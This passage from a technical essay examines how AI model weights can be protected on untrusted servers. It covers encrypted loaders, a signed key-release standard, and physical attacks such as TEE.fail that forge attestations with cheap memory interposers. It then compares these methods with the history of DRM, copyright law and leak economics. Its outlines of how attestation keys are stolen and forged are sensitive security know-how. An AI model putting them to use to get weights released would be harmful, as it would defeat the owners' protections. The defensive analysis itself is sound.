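Across all six model sizes, loading took two to six times as long in Transformers and six to twenty times as long in vLLM. The paper gives an average of about eight for vLLM, but its measurements average about 13. Decryption itself causes little of the delay. For one 300-megabyte tensor, it took 0.06 of 0.41 seconds, and copying data took almost all the rest, so better code should reduce the delay. Generation is as fast as before because the program decrypts each tensor only once and keeps the plaintext in memory.

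CryptoTensors uses only software, so an operator of an untrusted server who has a legitimate key can copy the decrypted weights from memory. The loader is supposed to check some of the release rules itself, but on an ordinary machine the operator could replace it with one that skips those checks. The readable header also reveals the names and shapes of the tensors, and therefore much of the architecture.

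Zhu and colleagues assume a trustworthy key service and leave connecting to one for future work. Their format would be a sensible way to deliver weights to an enclave, but it can't replace the enclave.

### A signed policy for each model

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard in September 2026 called Weight Custody Manifest, which covers the rules under which a key service releases a model's key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the standard is meant for labs whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. A contract can forbid these customers from copying the weights, but it gives the lab no technical way to stop them.

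In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence a server must present. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest. The key service also keeps its own record of which manifest applies, because an attacker could otherwise write a more permissive one and sign it with their own valid keys.

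The key release follows the sequence above, including the challenge and the enclave's own public key. The enclave must then renew its permission at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and wipe the key.

Siddique ran the public example with two measurements. The key service released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused the other with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". The example uses made-up attestations and no real weights or enclave, so it tests only the logic of the rules. The 91 cases in the standard's test suite, which OPAQUE's software passes, also test only that logic. They skip the cryptographic checks for GPUs, and Siddique calls the run a self-test rather than independent certification.

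OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, according to Help Net Security. The standard is still a preview, and model owners would have to test it on the machines they plan to use.

Siddique acknowledges two limits of the manifest. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe, so an approved application with a function for exporting weights can still export them. Marking a program as "expired" also doesn't prove that it has erased the key from memory. Siddique leaves both problems to the people who build and review the serving software.

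### What the owner has to trust

With an enclave, the owner no longer has to trust the server operator's staff or operating system with the weights, though the operator can still switch the service off. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator is expected to launch the machines correctly and keep them available, but has no access to unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory.

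The owner has to trust the chip maker instead, because the chip maker designs the isolation and certifies the keys that sign attestations. A design mistake can expose every model on that type of chip, and a thief with the right signing key can forge attestations. In Cohere's service, Intel also runs the service that checks the attestations, so more depends on the same company. Somebody could also tamper with a chip or circuit board before it reaches the data centre.

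Security depends just as much on the software inside the enclave. A bug in the code that reads a user's input could let an outside attacker take over the loader and access the decrypted weights. An inference server depends on large software libraries, and a flaw in any of them could create the same risk. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* therefore recommends leaving out unnecessary packages and disabling interactive access for administrators.

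Side channels, such as timing and memory use, are another weakness. NVIDIA says its design doesn't cover them, and Cohere's *Security Model* lists them as a remaining risk.

### Attacks by someone who can open the machine

Server CPUs encrypt an enclave's memory, but to save time and space, current ones always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Anyone who can watch the memory can therefore tell when a value repeats, which was also the flaw in the fixed shuffle.

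TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025, exploits this. The researchers put a device between a server's memory and its circuit board and recorded the traffic, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They used the ciphertexts to recover secret keys that fully updated Intel servers use for attestation. Battering RAM, which another group published a few weeks earlier, attacked an older type of memory with a device costing about $50.

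An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement that an approved loader is running in an enclave while running an ordinary program instead. The signature is valid and the measurement is correct, so the key service encrypts the data key for the attacker. Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE's standard has the same limit, because a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or an attacker made it. TEE.fail reports that forged attestations could also bypass Nvidia's GPU protection.

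If the key service accepts any chip of a certain type, the attacker may be able to use one genuine server bought second-hand, without opening the machine that is supposed to run the model. The model's owner can reduce this risk by accepting only individual chips that it knows are in a guarded data centre.

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't cover physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, and Cohere lists deep physical access as a remaining risk. OPAQUE refers its readers to the research and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

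These replies are consistent with what the makers promised, but they leave RAND's first condition unmet. An owner who wants SL4 or SL5 has to add the physical protection, with guards, cameras and locked or tamper-evident cases. That is feasible in a large cloud data centre. On a customer's own premises, the guards work for the party the owner is worried about, and a network of volunteers' machines has no guards.

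The Confidential Computing Consortium says it aims to make reading an enclave's data uneconomical or impractical, not impossible. An attack that requires a $1,000 device and a bribed technician may well cost more than one company's customer records are worth, but it would be cheap compared with the value of a leading model's weights.

### Comparing the three methods

Companies accept these weaknesses mainly because encrypted computation is much slower. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates from different models and machines. The MPC estimate assumes that BERT-large normally takes less than a tenth of a second to process an input that took two servers 200 seconds with MPC.

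| Method | What the owner has to trust | Protection of the weights | Cost compared with ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Chip maker, its signing keys, the attested code, and physical security | Hidden from the operator's software and administrators, but in plaintext inside the hardware | Usually less than 10% extra on one GPU |
| Homomorphic encryption | The mathematics, and a key holder that checks what it decrypts | Never in plaintext on the server, but only if the owner encrypts them, which most systems don't do | At least hundreds of times with readable weights, and more with encrypted ones |
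| MPC with two servers | Two operators that don't collude and, in many protocols, follow the rules | Hidden from each operator alone, but readable if someone combines both shares | Probably thousands of times in running time, plus heavy network traffic |

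## Where does the comparison with digital rights management fail?

The comparison with digital rights management (DRM), which is technical control over how a buyer may use content, fails for methods that don't decrypt model weights on the server. People can use a model without receiving its weights, whereas a viewer has to receive the film. Film studios and record companies used DRM to protect files on machines they didn't control, with poor results. Some engineers take that record as proof that nobody can protect model weights on someone else's server, and they are largely right about methods that decrypt the weights there.

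### Encrypted file, licence and player

Ross Anderson (2020) explains the basic idea of digital rights management in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his textbook on computer security. The seller encrypts a film and lets anyone download the encrypted file. The buyer gets a separate licence, which lists what the buyer may do and contains the film's key, encrypted with a key unique to that buyer. The player opens the licence and decrypts the film, and the seller relies on the player to enforce the list.

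```
file       Encrypt(content key, film)
licence    Encrypt(buyer's key, content key)  +  rules, such as "play until 1 May"
```

Digital rights management also uses envelope encryption, with a film in place of the weights. The seller encrypts the film once and makes a new licence for each buyer.

Streaming works much the same way. *MPEG-CENC* (Buchanan, 2024) describes a decryption module on the viewer's device that proves to the streaming service that it is genuine, receives the key and decrypts the video. The module may consist of software, secure hardware or both, and is meant to prevent the viewer from looking inside. The three main systems are Google's Widevine, Apple's FairPlay and Microsoft's PlayReady, which run on billions of devices, according to *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023).

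### How DRM failed, and where it held

The DVD's protection was weak from the start. According to Anderson, its designers chose 40-bit keys to satisfy US export rules, but their mistakes reduced the effective length to 16 bits, which left an attacker about 65,000 keys to try instead of a trillion. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked out the algorithm and wrote a program that decrypted the discs. Industry lawyers got injunctions against people who posted the program, and protesters printed it on T-shirts.

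Blu-ray discs use stronger encryption, but people have collected the keys. Lecture notes by Krzyzanowski (2022) describe a public database with 20,231 keys for individual discs. Anyone who looks up the right key can decrypt the film without attacking the cipher.

Pay-TV protection lasted longer. In the 1990s, each subscriber had a smartcard that gave the television box a new key about every half-second. Pirates copied the cards, and by mid-1995 the British satellite broadcaster Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to them. The operators sent out new cards, found ways to disable the copies and eventually built secret algorithms into the chips, so that only a handful of laboratories could reverse-engineer them. They hired many of those laboratories as consultants and took the main commercial pirates to court. Anderson writes that the industry put those pirates out of business.

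DRM that relies only on software still breaks regularly. In 2020 Google was fixing the software version of Widevine for the second time in two years, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). Google said the flaw didn't affect the two higher security levels. Streaming services already limited the damage by sending only low-quality video and audio to devices that used the software version. Widevine on desktop computers is still entirely software (Roudot and Sabt, 2026).

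### A "decentralized Netflix"

Proxy re-encryption suits DRM because it turns a key encrypted for the seller into one encrypted for the buyer. *NuCypher KMS* (Egorov et al.) proposed using it for a "decentralized Netflix", in which strangers' machines pass on films they can't decrypt.

The film company would encrypt each block with its own data key and wrap that key under a public key for the channel. The proxies would re-encrypt the wrapped keys for viewers who had paid. Since each request takes time, every block would also carry the wrapped key for the next one. With ten-second blocks, a two-hour film would need 720 re-encryptions per viewer, or about 19 seconds of work on the old server that Ateniese and colleagues tested.

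Egorov and colleagues thought withdrawing access would hardly matter for films, because anyone who has decrypted one has bought it. They worried more that a proxy's operator might recognise an expensive film, offer the buyer a lower price and cut out the seller. They suggested hiding the buyer's identity from the proxies to prevent this.

Intertrust, one of the oldest DRM companies, holds a patent on a similar service. *Content management systems and methods using proxy reencryption* (Rao, Tarjan and Maher) describes a system that receives a film's wrapped key and a viewer's public key and returns the film's key wrapped for that viewer. In the patent's first claim, a protected program decrypts the key and encrypts it again, whereas true proxy reencryption converts the key without decrypting it. The company running the service still shouldn't see the key, but this depends on how well the program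 is protected.

Both proposals keep the film from the companies and machines between the seller and the viewer, but neither is designed to keep it from the viewer's own player.

### What a server and a media player have in common

Anderson writes that the seller of a film sees the owner of the PC that plays it as the "enemy". A model owner is in the same position whenever a server decrypts the weights, because the operator controls the machine and the machine holds either the data key or the plaintext. Buchanan argues that a determined attacker can always extract keys from a player, whether its makers hide them in software or store them in secure hardware.

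An attacker can do even more with the secret that a decryption module uses to prove that it is genuine. Anyone who extracts it can replace the module with their own program and ask the streaming service for keys directly. They still need a subscription, but can then get the keys to any film it covers. Buchanan considers this perhaps the hardest attack to achieve and the easiest to repeat. TEE.fail showed that a stolen attestation key has the same effect on a service that releases model keys.

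It is also hard to know how long a disguise will last. Intel paid Anderson and his colleagues to spend two weeks attacking a DVD player program whose code it had scrambled. They got about halfway, and Intel told its customers that Cambridge couldn't break it. Johansen later spent a month on the code and broke it. A company that disguises its weights by shuffling them should be cautious about a failed attack, since the attackers may only have needed more time.

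### Passing on a film and running a model

A machine that relays a film only stores and sends bytes. It doesn't need to read them, so re-encryption is enough to protect the film there. An inference server also has to multiply by the weights, so re-encryption alone protects the model only on its way to the server.

In the proposed decentralised Netflix, the untrusted machines sit in the middle of the chain. In a decentralised ChatGPT built the same way, the untrusted inference server would take the place of the viewer's television at the end of the chain, where the design offers no protection.

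Payment also works differently. The viewer has paid for the film by the time the player decrypts it, so the seller mostly has what it wanted. A hosting company hasn't bought the model. It decrypts the weights before it has served any users, and the owner wants its access to end with the contract. Withdrawing access is therefore essential for weights, though it hardly matters for films. Re-encrypting the weights can't guarantee this, because the company may have kept a decrypted copy.

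### The analog hole

A film has to reach the viewer's eyes and ears unencrypted, so anyone can point a camera at the screen. Engineers call this the analog hole. Buchanan says filming the screen is too low-tech to prevent, although watermarks can discourage it. The picture quality is poor, but a pirate can get a much better copy by recording the signal on its way to the screen.

DRM remains vulnerable even with secure hardware, because decrypted audio must eventually leave the protected area to reach the playback hardware. A tool by Björn Ruytenberg of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam intercepts it there, though he says in slides from 2026 that the industry believes hardware-backed DRM to be unbreakable.

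Neither the user nor the server's operator needs to see a model's weights, because the user needs only the model's answer. With homomorphic encryption, the server can compute that answer while the weights stay encrypted, so the owner can in principle keep them secret permanently. DRM can't do this for a film, however strong its encryption, because viewers have to see the film itself.

Enclaves benefit from this difference too. They hold the weights in plaintext, but only the answers need to leave, so an attack like Ruytenberg's would capture text instead of weights. To get the weights, an attacker has to break into the enclave itself.

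The closest equivalent of the analog hole for a model is training an imitation on its answers, but this captures much less of the original. One recording of a two-hour film at 24 frames a second captures all 172,800 frames. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so an imitator can collect only a tiny sample of the answers and has to train a model to guess the rest.

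Licensed chip designs are a closer precedent for model weights than films are, since a circuit can work in a camera without anyone seeing its design. In an example from Anderson, a camera company pays for 100,000 copies of a circuit, and 200,000 cameras appear on the market. The company, its factory or both may have cheated. Chip makers offer encrypted design files to prevent such overproduction. It is harder to stop a customer from reusing a circuit in another product, so some designers license their best work only to large firms. Similarly, a model owner might find it easier to choose a trustworthy host than to control an untrustworthy one.

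### Paying for protection with every token

DRM requires very little computation. In the CryptoTensors tests, ordinary decryption ran at about five gigabytes a second. At that speed, a four-gigabyte film takes 0.8 seconds to decrypt, or about 0.01% of its two-hour running time. The player decrypts each part once and then shows it like any unencrypted video.

Decrypting weights into memory likewise adds a delay only once, whereas homomorphic encryption slows down every token. Even with weights the server can read, Bel-0 would take about five minutes to write a 500-token answer that its unencrypted counterpart finishes in under four seconds.

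Encrypted computation closes the analog hole for model weights, but it adds overhead to every token. A model owner therefore has to decide whether the protection is worth the overhead, a decision the film industry never faced.

### What a single leak costs

A leaked disc key exposes one film, so the studio loses some sales but can release another film the next month. A leaked model may be most of what its owner has to sell, and the thief can fine-tune it for new purposes, including ones the owner trained it to refuse.

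Pay-TV operators could recover from a leaked key because their customers kept wanting new programmes. One system could shut out a copied card and give all other subscribers a new key in fewer than fifty broadcast messages, even with ten million subscribers. The pirates' old keys could not decrypt later broadcasts. If a model is stolen, new keys protect only the owner's next model, so the owner has to wait for the stolen one to become outdated.

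Pirates also have to find customers, which exposes them. Anderson describes a cable station that advertised a free T-shirt but hid the phone number from its legitimate viewers, so the people who rang were the pirates' customers. A company or government that steals a model can run it privately for years without seeking customers. If it sells access instead, the owner might recognise the model by its answers.

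The attackers differ as well. A teenager broke the DVD's protection, and a British pirate paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's cards. Nevo and colleagues at RAND designed their highest security level to withstand the most capable states, which can spend far more and don't fear a lawsuit. Sky could also tolerate losing 5% of its revenue, whereas one successful theft is enough to end a model's secrecy.

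Model owners can have far fewer devices to protect than film companies do. A film company can't inspect the billions of phones and televisions in people's homes, and someone can extract and release a perfect copy from a single insecure player. A model may run on a few thousand chips in a dozen buildings, few enough to check and guard. This advantage largely disappears if the chips belong to customers or volunteers.

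A file's large size protects it less than it seems to. Anderson observes that size once protected digital music, because an uncompressed CD took up 650 megabytes. The MP3 format then shrank a song to a few megabytes, and by 1998 MP3s made up about 40% of the network traffic at MIT.

| File | Size | Time to copy at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed music CD | 650 MB | 52 seconds |
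| DVD film | 4 GB | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 21 minutes |
| Model with a trillion weights | 2 TB | 44 hours |

Weights can be compressed too. Many models still work well when each weight is rounded from two bytes to half a byte, which would cut the transfer time from 44 hours to 11. Data centres also have much faster connections. At ten gigabits per second, copying the full two terabytes would take 27 minutes.

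An owner who controls the building's network connection can cap how much data leaves the building each day. A billion tokens of answers a day is about two gigabytes. If the daily cap were four gigabytes, a thief using all the spare capacity would need 1,000 days to send out two terabytes of weights. But on an untrusted server, the operator controls the connection and can also carry out a disk.

### The law protects films better

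Copyright law gave the film industry protection beyond encryption. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits breaking the encryption that controls access to a copyrighted work, as well as making or distributing tools for doing so. It also created a procedure for copyright owners to have copies removed from websites. Norway prosecuted Johansen over his DVD program, but a court acquitted him on appeal in 2003.

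Weights may not qualify for copyright. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives two reasons. US copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process determines the individual weights. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights arguably fall under this exclusion because they specify how a computer turns an input into an output. The paper cites scholars who see similar problems in Canadian and EU law.

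The DMCA's rules against breaking encryption protect only copyrighted works. If weights aren't copyrighted, an operator who breaks the encryption around them probably doesn't violate those rules, however strong the encryption is. Henderson and Lemley focus on models that companies publish or offer to users and don't examine encrypted weights on a rented server. Their conclusions are predictions, since courts have hardly tested these questions.

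An owner who rents servers has other legal options:

- **Hacking law.** The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an intruder who breaks into the server. It fits an operator's own staff less well, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people who are allowed to use a system don't violate the act merely by misusing what they find there.
- **Contract.** The hosting agreement can forbid copying. But it binds only the operator, so the owner can't use it against a stranger who later obtains the weights.
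- **Trade secrets.** Weights that the owner has kept confidential are a much better fit for this area of law than for copyright. However, the law permits reverse engineering, and an operator might argue that this is what it did to its own machine.

The trade-secret claim is probably the strongest of these, especially if the hosting contract requires secrecy. But it gets much weaker once the weights have spread across the internet, whereas a film company could still send copyright notices at that point. Technical protection therefore matters more for weights than for films, because the owner of the weights has weaker legal remedies after a leak.

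### Is securing weights pointless?

Alec Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, answers RAND's recommendations with three stories from his career. Companies and governments tried to control the source code of Unix, the spread of cryptography, and the copying of music and films. All three attempts failed, and he expects attempts to control model weights to fail too.

He considers Unix the closest parallel. Its owner, AT&T, let universities see the code under strict legal conditions that they largely ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code for about twenty years, until Linux offered a free alternative around 1995 and most commercial versions of Unix died out. With AI, he points out, hobbyists were running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs less than two years after the first leak of a big technology company's model.

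Muffett accepts RAND's advice as ordinary security practice and would apply it to a company's personnel database, but he calls it "utterly useless in the real world" for something as big as a frontier model. He thinks companies should publish as much as they can and stay ahead by inventing faster, and that companies relying on politicians and lawyers to protect their lead will lose it.

The argument combines the prediction that weights will leak with the prediction that they will lose their value anyway. The Unix example mainly supports the second prediction. Linux was a new program, so AT&T would have lost its market even if nobody had copied a line of its code. Likewise, the hobbyists' 671-billion-parameter model had been published by its developer, DeepSeek, rather than stolen.

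Even perfect encryption wouldn't answer the second prediction, because it can't stop a competitor from giving away an equally good model. But volunteers could write Linux on their own computers, whereas training a leading model takes a data centre. Free alternatives will therefore keep appearing only as long as somebody who can pay for that training chooses to publish the results. Until somebody releases an equivalent model, secrecy preserves the owner's lead. A year's lead may be worth a great deal commercially, and RAND also wants the delay because it would keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

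Cryptography is a poor parallel for the first prediction because a programmer can write a working cipher from a textbook description, but even the most detailed description of a model doesn't contain its weights. Rebuilding them means paying for the training again.

The software industry's history also counts against the claim that secrets always get out. Anderson wrote in 2008 that software as a service might be the "ultimate" DRM, because customers can't buy the program or use it offline. He says this model removes the problem of copy protection, and the industry has since adopted it. Online game makers have also adopted it, and can give away the part that runs on the player's computer because the important logic stays on a server.

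AI companies that answer prompts from their own machines already avoid giving users a copy of the weights. An owner loses that protection by moving the model to an untrusted server, and homomorphic encryption is meant to restore it there. Muffett's stories about leaks are therefore a good guide to what happens when many people receive readable copies, but a much less useful one when nobody does.

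### Applying DRM's lessons

Enclaves developed directly from DRM. In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel and others tried to build DRM into the PC. The attempt failed, but Anderson traces several security features back to it, including Intel's SGX enclaves. DRM's history of stolen device secrets therefore applies to enclaves with little change. Enclaves are also vulnerable to side channels, which *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* lists among the design weaknesses of all three major DRM systems.

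An owner can also match quality to security, as streaming services do, by keeping its best model in guarded data centres and sending only a smaller one, whose theft would do less harm, to customers' premises. Enclaves in a guarded building should protect a model considerably better than DRM protects films. Enclaves on a customer's premises are much closer to DRM, because the customer has physical access to the hardware, as a pirate does to a film player.

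The comparison suggests using re-encryption where film companies would, between the owner and the machines it trusts. DRM also offers a way to trace leaks. Apple's music store once hid a mark in each song that identified the buyer. A model owner could similarly give each operator a copy with slightly different weights, but would then have to encrypt and store two terabytes per operator instead of re-wrapping one data key. A thief might also erase the mark by changing all the weights slightly.

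DRM's failures are least relevant to homomorphic encryption. Attackers took films and keys from players that had to decrypt the films, but a server can compute on homomorphically encrypted weights without decrypting them. Breaking a sound homomorphic scheme would mean solving a mathematical problem that researchers have studied in public for years. DVDs used a rushed cipher with short keys, so that cipher's failure is a reason to distrust hurried or secret designs, not encryption in general.

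One DRM attack does carry over. Buchanan found a way to decrypt films without learning the key, by getting the player's own decryption module to do it. The video format encrypts data without authenticating it, so the module can't detect that it is decrypting something it shouldn't. In the Silver Platter attack, a server exploits the same weakness by submitting encrypted weights in place of an answer.
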